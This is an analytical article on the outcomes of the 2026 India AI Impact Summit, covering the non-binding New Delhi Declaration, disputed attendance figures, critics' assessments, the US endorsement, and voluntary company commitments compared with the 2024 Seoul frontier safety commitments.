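# Critical assessments of the India AI Impact Summit's outcomes and participation

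## The summit, its aims and the timing of the criticism

The India AI Impact Summit, which the Indian government hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, combined a diplomatic meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) with a very large public exhibition. It was the fourth in a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, and the first held in the Global South. Its main political outcome was the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, a non-binding text that governments and international organisations endorsed.

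Indian ministers called the event a grand success. Critics said that the Declaration was not binding, that business announcements overshadowed governance, and that civil society (rights groups, unions, public-interest researchers and other organisations outside government and business) had little influence. Many visitors also found the event badly run. Some of the best-known criticism was made before the organisers released the Declaration, so its claims about the Declaration were predictions.

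### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The summit series began with worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On 1–2 November 2023 the British government brought 28 countries and the European Union (EU) together at Bletchley Park. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026), a study from an Indian defence institute, attributes the initiative to concerns that people would misuse AI, for example to develop a chemical or biological weapon, and that humans would lose control of it. AI companies agreed to give government agencies early access to their models for safety tests. Britain turned a temporary taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and several other governments set up their own.

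South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU agreed there to link their AI safety institutes in a network, and 16 companies signed voluntary commitments on frontier AI safety. The hosts also put innovation and inclusion on the agenda, which Lele and Pradhan think diluted the focus on risk.

The Paris summit in February 2025 was a sharper break. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired what the hosts now called an AI Action Summit, and France steered it towards economic opportunity. The United States and Britain declined to endorse the final statement, for different reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance had warned that heavy European regulation could hold back innovation, while the British government said the text lacked clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Days later Britain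 renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The move away from safety was therefore well under way before India took over as host.

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, found 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. The decline is clear enough, although counting words is a crude method and one of the New Delhi working groups did have "safe" in its name.

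Observers disagree about whether this was a good direction. Singh and colleagues say the conversation matured and broadened to include questions that matter to poorer countries, such as who controls the computing power that AI needs. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group critical of the AI industry, called the same shift from safety to action to impact a dilution. It added that technology executives flock to these summits while ignoring other forums on global governance. The word count is consistent with both accounts. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

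### Exhibition, leaders' day and working groups

Earlier summits in the series were typically by invitation. India kept an invitation-only core but added a trade fair that anyone could register for. The exhibition took up ten arenas and more than 70,000 square metres at Bharat Mandapam, a convention complex in New Delhi. Deccan Chronicle's *Over 2.5 Lakh Register for AI Impact Summit* (2026; a lakh is 100,000) lists the organisers' plans: 13 country and regional pavilions, more than 600 start-ups, and over 500 sessions with some 3,250 speakers.

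Ordinary registrants could attend the summit except on 19 February, the leaders' day, when the organisers closed the venue to them and held restricted sessions. The summit's two parts were so distinct that Lele and Pradhan, writing in January, gave its dates as 19–20 February only.

The event was due to end on 20 February. Officials added a day and kept the exhibition open until 8 pm instead of 6 pm because registrations had exceeded their estimates, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21* (2026). The extra day also gave more time for diplomacy. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology (IT), told reporters on 20 February that more than 70 signatories had joined the Declaration, that ministers were still in talks, and that the number would probably pass 80 by the close, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's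 *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

For the content, the organisers used a scheme with Sanskrit names. Three themes, the "sutras", were People, Planet and Progress. Under them sat seven working groups, the "chakras":

- human capital, meaning skills and changes in work
- inclusion for social empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- science
- resilience, innovation and efficiency, which covered the energy and resources that AI consumes
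- democratising AI resources, or access to computing power, data and models
- economic development and social good

The government said more than 100 countries took part in the groups. Indian officials and academics led the groups alongside foreign co-chairs. For example, a department head from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras co-chaired the group on safe and trusted AI with Brazil and Japan, and the top civil servant in India's power ministry co-chaired the resilience group with France.

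### What the government said success would be

In December 2025, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house of parliament that the summit would produce "actionable recommendations" for the long term rather than immediate binding regulations. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 reflects India's growing role in global AI discussions* (2025) put that contrast in its subheading. Critics who fault the summit for passing no binding rules are therefore applying a standard the government had rejected in advance. It may still be the right standard, but India did not break a promise by failing to meet it.

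A second aim was to widen access to AI. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in the IT ministry, said that a few places and companies increasingly held the world's AI capabilities, and that the summit should help to "democratise" them. According to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI*, this meant sharing computing power, data and models more fairly, so that countries could build AI for their own needs.

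In *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, a brief from the National University of Singapore, Nachiappan (2026) interprets the talk of democratisation partly as a hedge against rules that rich countries might write. On this reading, India wanted to attract investment and shape international norms without committing itself to a binding global regime. This fits Prasada's statement to parliament well.

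The summit's boldest aim was to produce results. In a January paper, the Press Information Bureau referred to "measurable social and economic outcomes". Its *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), published in February, eight days before the opening, announced a "transition from dialogue to delivery". Yet the second paper sets no target for the summit and no date for checking one. The "measurable outcomes" it lists under the resilience group are a forecast of India's data-centre capacity in 2030, the country's rank among contributors to public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already committed to making. These are facts and forecasts about the Indian AI sector, not results of the summit.

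After the event, Prasada described its purpose more modestly. *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*, in The Tribune, reported the minister's written reply to members of parliament, in which he said that the summit was a platform for collaboration and investment and was not designed to estimate economic growth or job creation. The government had spent 650 million rupees on it by 9 March. It is reasonable for a summit not to forecast growth, but the reply gave no way to measure the outcomes that were supposed to be measurable. The government's own words still provide two tests: whether anyone acts on the recommendations, and whether poorer countries gain better access to AI.

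### How many people came

Official attendance figures run from 250,000 to 600,000, and they count different things.

The lowest attendance figure is a count of registrations. Shortly before the summit, the IT ministry had reported about 35,000 registrations, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit registers over 35000 participants*. On the opening day, Krishnan said there were more than 250,000 and that the organisers had set no limit because they never expected such demand. Some people who registered will have stayed away, and others will have come on several days.

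Statements made during the week are harder to reconcile. *Vaishnaw apologises for Day 1 chaos at India AI Impact Summit* (Voice&Data, 2026) reported that on 17 February Vaishnaw said more than 70,000 people had attended. By the next morning, he was saying that over 250,000 people had been at the exhibition the day before, according to *Over 2.5 Lakh At AI Summit In Delhi On Day 2* (Mukesh, 2026). Such a jump in one day is hard to believe, and the second figure was most likely the registration total again, though Vaishnaw did not say so. A similar figure, 250,946, is not a measure of attendance but the number of people who signed a pledge on responsible AI within 24 hours, which set a Guinness World Record.

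Vaishnaw also said on 20 February that more than 500,000 visitors had enjoyed the exhibition, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). *Scaling the summit* (2026), in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, gives the same number for all six days but calls it "footfalls", which is more plausible. Each entry counts as one footfall, so 250,000 registered people who came twice each on average would produce 500,000.

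The highest figure, about 600,000 in-person attendees, appeared after the summit. The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026), an ANI news agency report published on 2 March, gave this figure along with more than 900,000 cumulative online views. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a blog post on the website of the government's National e-Governance Division, repeats both numbers, and Singh and colleagues also use the 600,000. The added day may explain part of the rise from 500,000. None of these statements includes a counting method, so it is safest to treat the two larger attendance figures as counts of visits and assume that considerably fewer people attended.

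Supporters have cited the crowds as evidence that the New Delhi summit was far larger than earlier ones. IANS's *Unlike thousands elsewhere, lakhs turned up for India AI Summit* (2026) quotes a former IT minister who contrasted its more than 300,000 attendees with a few thousand or fewer at each earlier summit. This compares a public fair with closed meetings. Diplomatic attendance is a better basis for comparison. The foreign ministry counted 20 world leaders, 45 ministerial delegations and 100 countries in New Delhi, and the Paris summit had also drawn representatives of more than 100 countries.

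### When the critics wrote

The organisers released the Declaration on Saturday 21 February. The main assessments fall on either side of that date:

- January: the AI Now Institute published its critique of the summit series, a month before the opening.
- 15 February: Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, criticised the programme on the eve of the event. Apar Gupta is the founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group.
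- 18 February: Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, gave a mid-summit view. On the same day the London think tank behind Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) expected little progress on international governance.
- 20 February: Amnesty International's *India’s AI Impact Summit Fails to Rein in Destructive Practices* (2026) contrasted the speeches with the way the Indian state uses AI.
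- 21 February: the Declaration came out with the support of 86 countries, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the first complaints that the text was too generic to protect the public.
- 23 February: two early judgements of the outcome followed, Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) and, from an Indian think tank, Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*.
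- 4 March: DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) asked whether the Declaration would influence talks at the United Nations in July.
- 30 April: Singh and colleagues published their stocktaking, the most detailed of these.

An assessment's printed date does not always show how current it is. Nachiappan's brief is also dated 23 February, but it describes the Declaration as not yet final or public, which was already out of date by then. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, is undated but discusses the finished text, so it belongs with the later group.

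Gupta acknowledged that part of the argument was a prediction, calling it "a reasonable forecast". JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) quoted the line about spectacle as criticism of the summit's "outcomes", although Gupta wrote it before the summit had produced any.

The early pieces still have value as evidence. Gupta could read the published programme and Sinha could watch the event, so their reports on either don't depend on what the Declaration contained. Only their expectations of the Declaration need checking against its text. The same applies to early praise, since Vaishnaw declared the summit a grand success on 20 February, a day before the Declaration was released and while he was still collecting signatures.

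## The New Delhi Declaration and its lack of binding terms

Governments endorsed a text without legal force, as the early critics had expected. The Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has fewer than 1,000 words before the list of endorsers. It consists of a preamble, seven short parts, one for each of the summit's working groups, and a conclusion. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, at least once in each of the seven parts. The text contains no budget, target or deadline, and it assigns no institution to check what endorsers do.

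### What the endorsers agreed to

In the Declaration's seven parts, the participants "take note of" something six times, "recognize" something six times and "underscore" something once. Diplomats write "take note of" to acknowledge a document without approving its contents. The participants used the phrase for the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for widening access to AI resources, and for most of the other platforms and handbooks the working groups produced. A government that disagreed with the Charter could therefore still endorse the Declaration.

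The part on human capital comes closest to a programme. It lists education, training for public officials, AI literacy and better vocational courses as things the world needs if AI is to fulfil its promise, but no participant commits to provide or fund them. In the part on science, the participants recognise that removing barriers to research infrastructure can help scientists use AI, but they do not agree to remove any. The parts on economic growth and social empowerment each contain a general statement that AI can help and a note about a voluntary scheme for sharing what works.

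The only statements resembling promises are in the declaration's preamble and conclusion. In the preamble, the participants "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". In the conclusion, they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" and look forward to turning these into concrete actions. It is hard to see how a government could break these promises, because one more meeting would satisfy the first and the others don't name an action.

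Critics often conflate two complaints about the Declaration, that it is not binding and that it is vague. A government's voluntary promise can be precise enough for outsiders to check, and a treaty can bind states to terms so vague that they hardly matter. The table compares three of the Declaration's clauses with stronger versions, whose wording and figures are invented for illustration.

| The Declaration | A voluntary promise that outsiders could check | A binding rule |
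|---|---|---|
| Participants "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" | By the end of 2027, endorsers with public AI computing centres will offer 5% of the capacity to researchers from low-income countries and publish the hours used | Each party shall provide that share, and a secretariat shall report every year on parties that fall short |
| Participants "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" | Endorsers will ask their frontier AI developers for 30 days' access to each new model before release, and publish which ones agreed | Each party shall forbid the release of a frontier model that a public body has not tested, and shall fine developers that ignore the ban |
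| Participants "underscore the importance of developing energy efficient AI systems" | Endorsers will publish the electricity and water use of their data centres every year, using a common method | Each party shall require operators to report those figures and to meet a minimum efficiency standard |

The companies' agreement on early access at Bletchley Park shows that promises like those in the middle column are plausible. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an American executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing but still specifies a time limit. On energy, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged in July that all AI data centres run on renewable power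 by 2030. This was only an appeal, but it set a target that anyone can check. India could have made the Declaration more specific while keeping it voluntary, so the complaint that it is vague is more damaging than the complaint that it is not binding.

### The delay and the count

European governments had the declaration's text days before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper for a working party of national officials dated 10 February, contains a "revised" draft that matches the final version almost word for word. The draft has the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsers' names. On 13 February officials circulated the same wording in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). Negotiators had therefore settled the text at least three days before the summit opened.

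The Declaration came out a day late. Observers had expected it on Friday 20 February, when Vaishnaw told reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He declined to tell journalists what the consensus was about. The Declaration was still unpublished on Saturday afternoon, as Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported. The European drafts support Vaishnaw's explanation, since the wording received only small corrections between 10 and 21 February. The delay added signatories and did not weaken the text.

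According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, two international organisations had endorsed the text at release, in addition to the 86 countries. They were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Published totals differ because countries kept joining. The copy on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89 names, including Bangladesh. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February. Colombia has since brought the foreign ministry's list to 92, made up of 90 countries and the two organisations.

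Vaishnaw compared the tally with about 60 for the Paris statement, according to ThePrint's *All major countries signed India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). By that measure, New Delhi did much better. The list is weaker evidence of support in the Global South, because it includes all 27 EU members but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries, and omits South Africa, Nigeria, Argentina, Pakistan and Vietnam. Their absence does not prove that they objected, and Brazil, Indonesia, Egypt and Kenya did endorse the declaration.

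The BRICS group of emerging economies adopted a separate New Delhi Declaration at a summit in the city on 12 and 13 September 2026. That declaration covers AI along with terrorism and tariffs, as Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026) reported.

### Why the United States endorsed it

The United States and China matter far more than the other endorsers. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel whose findings Tanner and colleagues summarise. A global agreement without them would leave out most of the industry. The American endorsement was a surprise because the United States had not joined the Paris statement a year earlier. China's was less surprising, since its government presents itself as a champion of multilateral cooperation on AI.

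The United States' endorsement of the Declaration was also surprising because of its delegation's stance at the summit. On 20 February, the day before the organisers released the Declaration, the head of the delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

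In the speech, Kratsios argued that AI governance must be local because it has to fit the needs of particular people. He said central bureaucracies would slow the adoption of AI and, in the name of safety, make it more likely that someone would use the technology for tyrannical control. Rules based on speculative risks, he argued, would protect dominant companies and shut developing countries out. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum due to meet in July, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and suggested that even the renaming of the summits, from safety to action to impact, might be little more than "cosmetic". The United States instead offered American technology that countries could buy and run under their own control.

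Kratsios also warned governments against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The Declaration sacrifices no self-determination, so by that test it must be close to purely symbolic, yet the United States endorsed it. In practice the endorsement does not contradict the speech, because the Declaration contains no global governance for the United States to reject. It sets up no authority, mentions national sovereignty and national laws, and refers approvingly to "industry-led voluntary measures".

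Observers drew opposite conclusions from this. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told reporters that the text was "another round of generic voluntary promises". Dawn reported Kak's view that American support, after the refusal in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public. This is partly right, since Washington would not have endorsed a text that imposed costs on its leading companies. But Cuba, Iran, China and the whole EU endorsed the same text, and they have little in common with American AI companies. Such a broad list of endorsers is better evidence that the text contained almost nothing to oppose than that industry had captured it.

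*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by researchers from the Washington think tank Brookings who attended the summit, is more favourable. It notes the repeated use of "voluntary" and "non-binding", and suggests that the US endorsement might reveal some openness to cooperation on those terms, even though the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. The best defence of the Declaration's form is that rivals were willing to endorse the same text because it committed them to so little. Part of the commentary's evidence is weak, however. It cites Kratsios's remark that regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks are necessary, but he was explaining how to win the American public's trust in AI and was referring to a national framework.

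The declaration's voluntary form cannot fully explain why the United States endorsed it after staying out in Paris. The Paris statement was not binding either, so the content must have mattered too. Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. It also stayed out in Paris, and the New Delhi text does not address its complaints about the Paris statement, since it proposes no governance arrangements and does not mention national security. Perhaps British ministers saw no reason to stay out once the Americans had joined.

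Other US actions fit the Brookings interpretation, with a qualification. Washington likes voluntary cooperation, but it puts its effort into groups that it leads. During the summit it agreed a bilateral text with India that rejected the "paralysis of fear", according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. In June 2026 it gathered 34 other countries behind a broader version, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That statement is also softly worded, and its participants "express our desire" to pursue an approach that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. By contrast, American participation in the UN meeting in July remained at working level, with a White House adviser attending.

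### Whether the summit was too crowded

Three days before the Declaration came out, Chatham House argued that the summit was poorly suited to reaching agreement on governance and that its main track would not produce a meaningful one. It said the series had taken in more and more countries, companies and organisations since 2023, with competing aims, and that the summit had too many parties and too broad an agenda, spread over seven themes. It added that rivalry between the United States and China made agreement even harder.

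As a remedy, Chatham House proposed working in smaller groups and bringing the results to large gatherings later, an approach it called "splintering to scale". Scientists, officials, companies and civil society would develop solutions in expert or regional meetings. Once those solutions had proved effective, states skilled at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, could promote them more widely. The examples included the International AI Safety Report, a planned UN scientific panel, technical standards, and talks on "red lines" for risks such as bioterrorism. The think tank expected panels of scientists to win trust across political divides because their work is less political. It also warned that small groups can reproduce the power inequalities that hamper large ones.

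Chatham House's forecast was correct, since no governance agreement emerged, but it is less clear that crowding was the cause. The crowds in the exhibition halls could not have been, because negotiators had finished the text before the doors opened. The number of governments involved is a more plausible cause. Sharma, at the Takshashila Institution, thinks that including many parties generally makes a text less precise, and that 89 parties were bound to produce something "broad and generic". However, the Indian government had told parliament in December that it was not seeking binding rules, so it never tried to get the agreement that Chatham House predicted it would fail to get. The Bletchley declaration was not binding either, although far fewer countries supported it. If drafts from before 10 February become public, they may show how much the negotiators cut to win every party's support.

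Later events offer a better test of the remedy, and on the whole they favour it. Tanner and colleagues surveyed the summer's meetings in a briefing for a Brookings discussion among AI policy specialists, and several of the smaller ones got further than New Delhi did:

- The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France in June and agreed on a safer digital space for children. The measures include chatbots that adapt their language to the user's age and joint action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.
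- European standards bodies approved the first in a series of technical standards that support the EU's AI Act. This is close to the route that Chatham House had in mind, because regional experts wrote a standard that helps companies comply with binding law.
- The UN scientific panel, with 40 members from all the UN's regions, delivered its first report in July. Its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, on the ground that these would politicise the evidence.

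Nobody has yet done the scaling up, and some of the most active small groups are not the neutral expert gatherings Chatham House wanted. The American partnership statement came out of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The organization attracted no Western members and few African ones, and participants in the Brookings discussion described it as mostly optics. Several worried that the two projects would split AI governance into American and Chinese camps. The United States and China had both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February.

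Defenders of the summit usually answer complaints about overcrowding by saying that an imperfect summit is better than none, and Chatham House itself accepted this argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, made a similar point about the Declaration. Dawn quoted him calling its commitments "not completely inconsequential" and saying that the most important thing was that there were any. His assessment is generous, because the participants mostly take note in the text rather than commit to action.

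Sharma viewed the Declaration more favourably. It supports the multistakeholder principle, under which companies, researchers and civil society share in shaping a technology with governments. It also favours open-source AI and the wide spread of AI over a race to build the most advanced systems, and it has the backing of states that are otherwise in conflict, including Israel and Iran, and Russia and Ukraine. The last point is the strongest, because no small meeting would have put those four countries on one list. The first two are weaker, because the word "multistakeholder" appears twice with no procedure attached, and participants merely noted the charter on spreading AI. The range of endorsers is a fair argument for holding large summits, but it excuses the drafting only if a few checkable promises would have driven many of them away, and there is no public evidence either way.

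### The case for binding limits

Human rights groups wanted more than sharper voluntary promises. In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments*, Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at the organisation, called on states to adopt binding guardrails that clearly prohibit technologies incompatible with human rights. Amnesty also wants the public to have a real part in the decisions. It says that the summits as a whole have been "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections", and that the gap between what states do to protect people and the power of the AI industry grows each year.

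Amnesty's evidence from India includes an automated system in the state of Telangana, which it documented in 2024, that kept thousands of people from getting help with food, income and housing. In 2021 it investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad, the state's capital. These examples are good evidence for binding law because public authorities were responsible for the systems, and a voluntary commitment relies on the government to restrain itself. If a faulty database cuts off a family's food ration, a law could give the family a right to appeal to a judge, but the family cannot enforce a declaration in court. The Declaration offers no such remedy and does not contain the words "human rights", "privacy", "surveillance" or "discrimination".

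The argument has limits. Even a binding international text would have helped people in Telangana only if India had joined it and enforced it at home, so Indian law is the quicker remedy. Amnesty also does not explain how to persuade a country such as the United States, which rejects global governance of AI on principle. A group of willing states could go ahead without it, as the EU has done with the AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. But binding law can also be delayed. According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

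Amnesty's verdict on the summits is accurate if read literally. The summits have not produced binding protections for anyone's rights, although they have produced other results, most clearly the national safety institutes that followed Bletchley.

### What later meetings took from the text

The Declaration has had little visible effect on the UN's new forum. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, thought it might become a ceremonial footnote, and so far it looks much like one.

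The UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, five months before the New Delhi summit. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists the subjects the UN had chosen by then, including safe AI and the lack of AI capacity in developing countries. Any overlap between these subjects and the Declaration could therefore come from a source older than the Declaration.

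The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session's main document was a summary by the two co-chairs, which no government had to support even in the limited way the Declaration required. This is consistent with Chatham House's earlier point about crowded meetings.

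The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas in which the chairs saw views converging. Its passage on unequal access to computing power, data and skills closely resembles the Declaration, and both texts favour international and multistakeholder cooperation. The other two areas have less in common with the Declaration. The chairs wrote that countries must weigh AI's opportunities against its risks, and that governance must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life. The Declaration has no equivalent of the passage on rights.

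Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister representing India in Geneva, said that AI governance must rest on human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse, and that the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles, according to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*. Speakers may well have raised all three at the summit, but none of them is in the Declaration.

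The UN's consultations before the session, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help to explain the difference. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. Governments negotiated the Declaration among themselves, and it reflects their priorities.

Some of the work done around the summit reached Geneva through separate submissions to the UN. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes these submissions, which a group of researchers, companies and civil society organisations made during and after the New Delhi meeting. They were the group's own proposals and did not apply the Declaration.

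Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the UN forum a rare opportunity at a time when countries are losing places to cooperate. The forum also has weaknesses. Some participants in the Brookings discussion found the talk in Geneva abstract and pointed out that the forum has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

By September 2026, many governments wanted more than the Declaration had offered. World leaders called that month for stronger global oversight of frontier AI, according to Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026). India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, used the occasion to ask for greater inclusion of the Global South. His request was consistent with India's position in February, but greater inclusion does not settle who should oversee the most powerful models.

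The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, is the most obvious place to build on New Delhi. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that the Swiss government had worked closely with India on its preparations and secured the money by late January. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, confirmed the offer to host in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. ThePrint reported that Swiss officials saw Geneva as a chance to stress international law and fundamental rights. They would have to start almost from nothing on both subjects, since the Declaration's only references to law are to national laws.

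Consultations for the 2027 Geneva AI Summit began with an invitation-only round table on 1 April and an open call for written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will help shape its agenda, and a series of public events will precede it. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced these plans in August in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which does not mention the New Delhi Declaration or indicate whether governments will negotiate a new text.

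## Company commitments, shared platforms and the place of safety

The most specific promise made in New Delhi is also due by the Geneva summit. On 19 February 2026 Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises that the Indian government drew up and 13 AI developers signed. The summit's working groups also produced shared platforms, charters and guidance documents, most of which the Declaration mentions. Critics complained that the platforms duplicate existing work, and that the official outcomes leave out the dangers of frontier AI, which were the reason for the first summit.

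### What the companies promised

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's review of the summit, names 11 of the signatories. Seven are foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). Two other companies declined to sign. Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras professor who co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, mentioned the refusals in a June interview with Carnegie India, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), but did not name the companies.

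The first promise is to publish statistics on how people use AI. Companies will draw these from anonymised and aggregated usage data and release them directly or through international collaborations, as Kumar (2026) reported on the day of the announcement in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* The Asia Group gives the deadline as the next AI summit, now set for June 2027. The statistics are meant to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity.

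Ravindran argued that a government cannot judge how AI will change jobs until it knows which sectors have adopted it, and that adoption is uneven. Such figures could help a labour ministry plan its training courses if they showed, for example, that translators in its country use AI heavily and bookkeepers hardly at all. But the published descriptions of the promise do not mention figures for individual countries. A company could publish only a worldwide average, from which an Indian official would learn very little, and still say it had kept its word.

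In the second promise, signatories commit to help develop datasets, expertise and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) so that developers can evaluate AI in under-represented languages and cultural settings. The Indian IT ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), describes the promise as leaving companies "flexibility" over tools and methods. Companies could therefore report success after very different efforts, such as testing medical advice in twenty languages or small talk in two.

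Companies face only light checks on whether they keep the commitments. The Asia Group expects signatories to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, in which companies describe their own practices. Ravindran, who said the organisers had kept the required guarantees "lightweight", valued the commitments mainly because major developers had publicly agreed to consider the Global South.

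Outside observers disagreed about the company commitments. Fortune quoted Stuart Russell's hope that they would begin a process leading to "binding international agreements". Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, saw them as serving the companies' goal of deploying AI at huge scale, with little regard for human or environmental costs. Both work on open knowledge and shared digital resources. Their suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, since a company that improves its model's Tamil or Swahili will gain customers. This incentive makes the companies more likely to keep the second promise, but it also means they conceded little by making it.

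### The comparison with Seoul

The obvious benchmark for the company commitments made at the India summit is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which were much more demanding. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 at launch | 13 |
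| Main subject | Severe risks from frontier AI | How people use AI, and how well it works across languages |
| What companies publish | A safety framework, by the Paris summit | Anonymised usage statistics, by the Geneva summit |
| Testing | Risk assessment before release and, "as appropriate", during training, plus attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | Evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural settings |
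| Limits on risk | Each company defines the level of risk it would treat as intolerable | Not covered |
| Duty to stop | No development or release if safeguards cannot keep risk below that level | Not covered |
| Security | Protection of unreleased models against theft and insiders | Not covered |
| Outside scrutiny | Companies explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in assessing risk | Progress reports through existing voluntary schemes |

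The Seoul commitments centred on thresholds for intolerable risk, and the New Delhi commitments contain nothing comparable. For example, a company might decide that it would be intolerable for a model to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It then tests how close each model comes to that point and adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. If the safeguards don't work well enough, the company has promised to withhold the model or even stop developing it.

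IAPS called this a retreat, and in content it clearly was, but the New Delhi commitments did not cancel the earlier ones, and all seven foreign companies that the Asia Group names had signed both. The Seoul promises were also weaker in practice than on paper. Companies set their own thresholds and may withhold commercially sensitive information, and the phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. IAPS found that several signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they had pledged for the Paris summit, and that their record on transparency and external evaluation was uneven.

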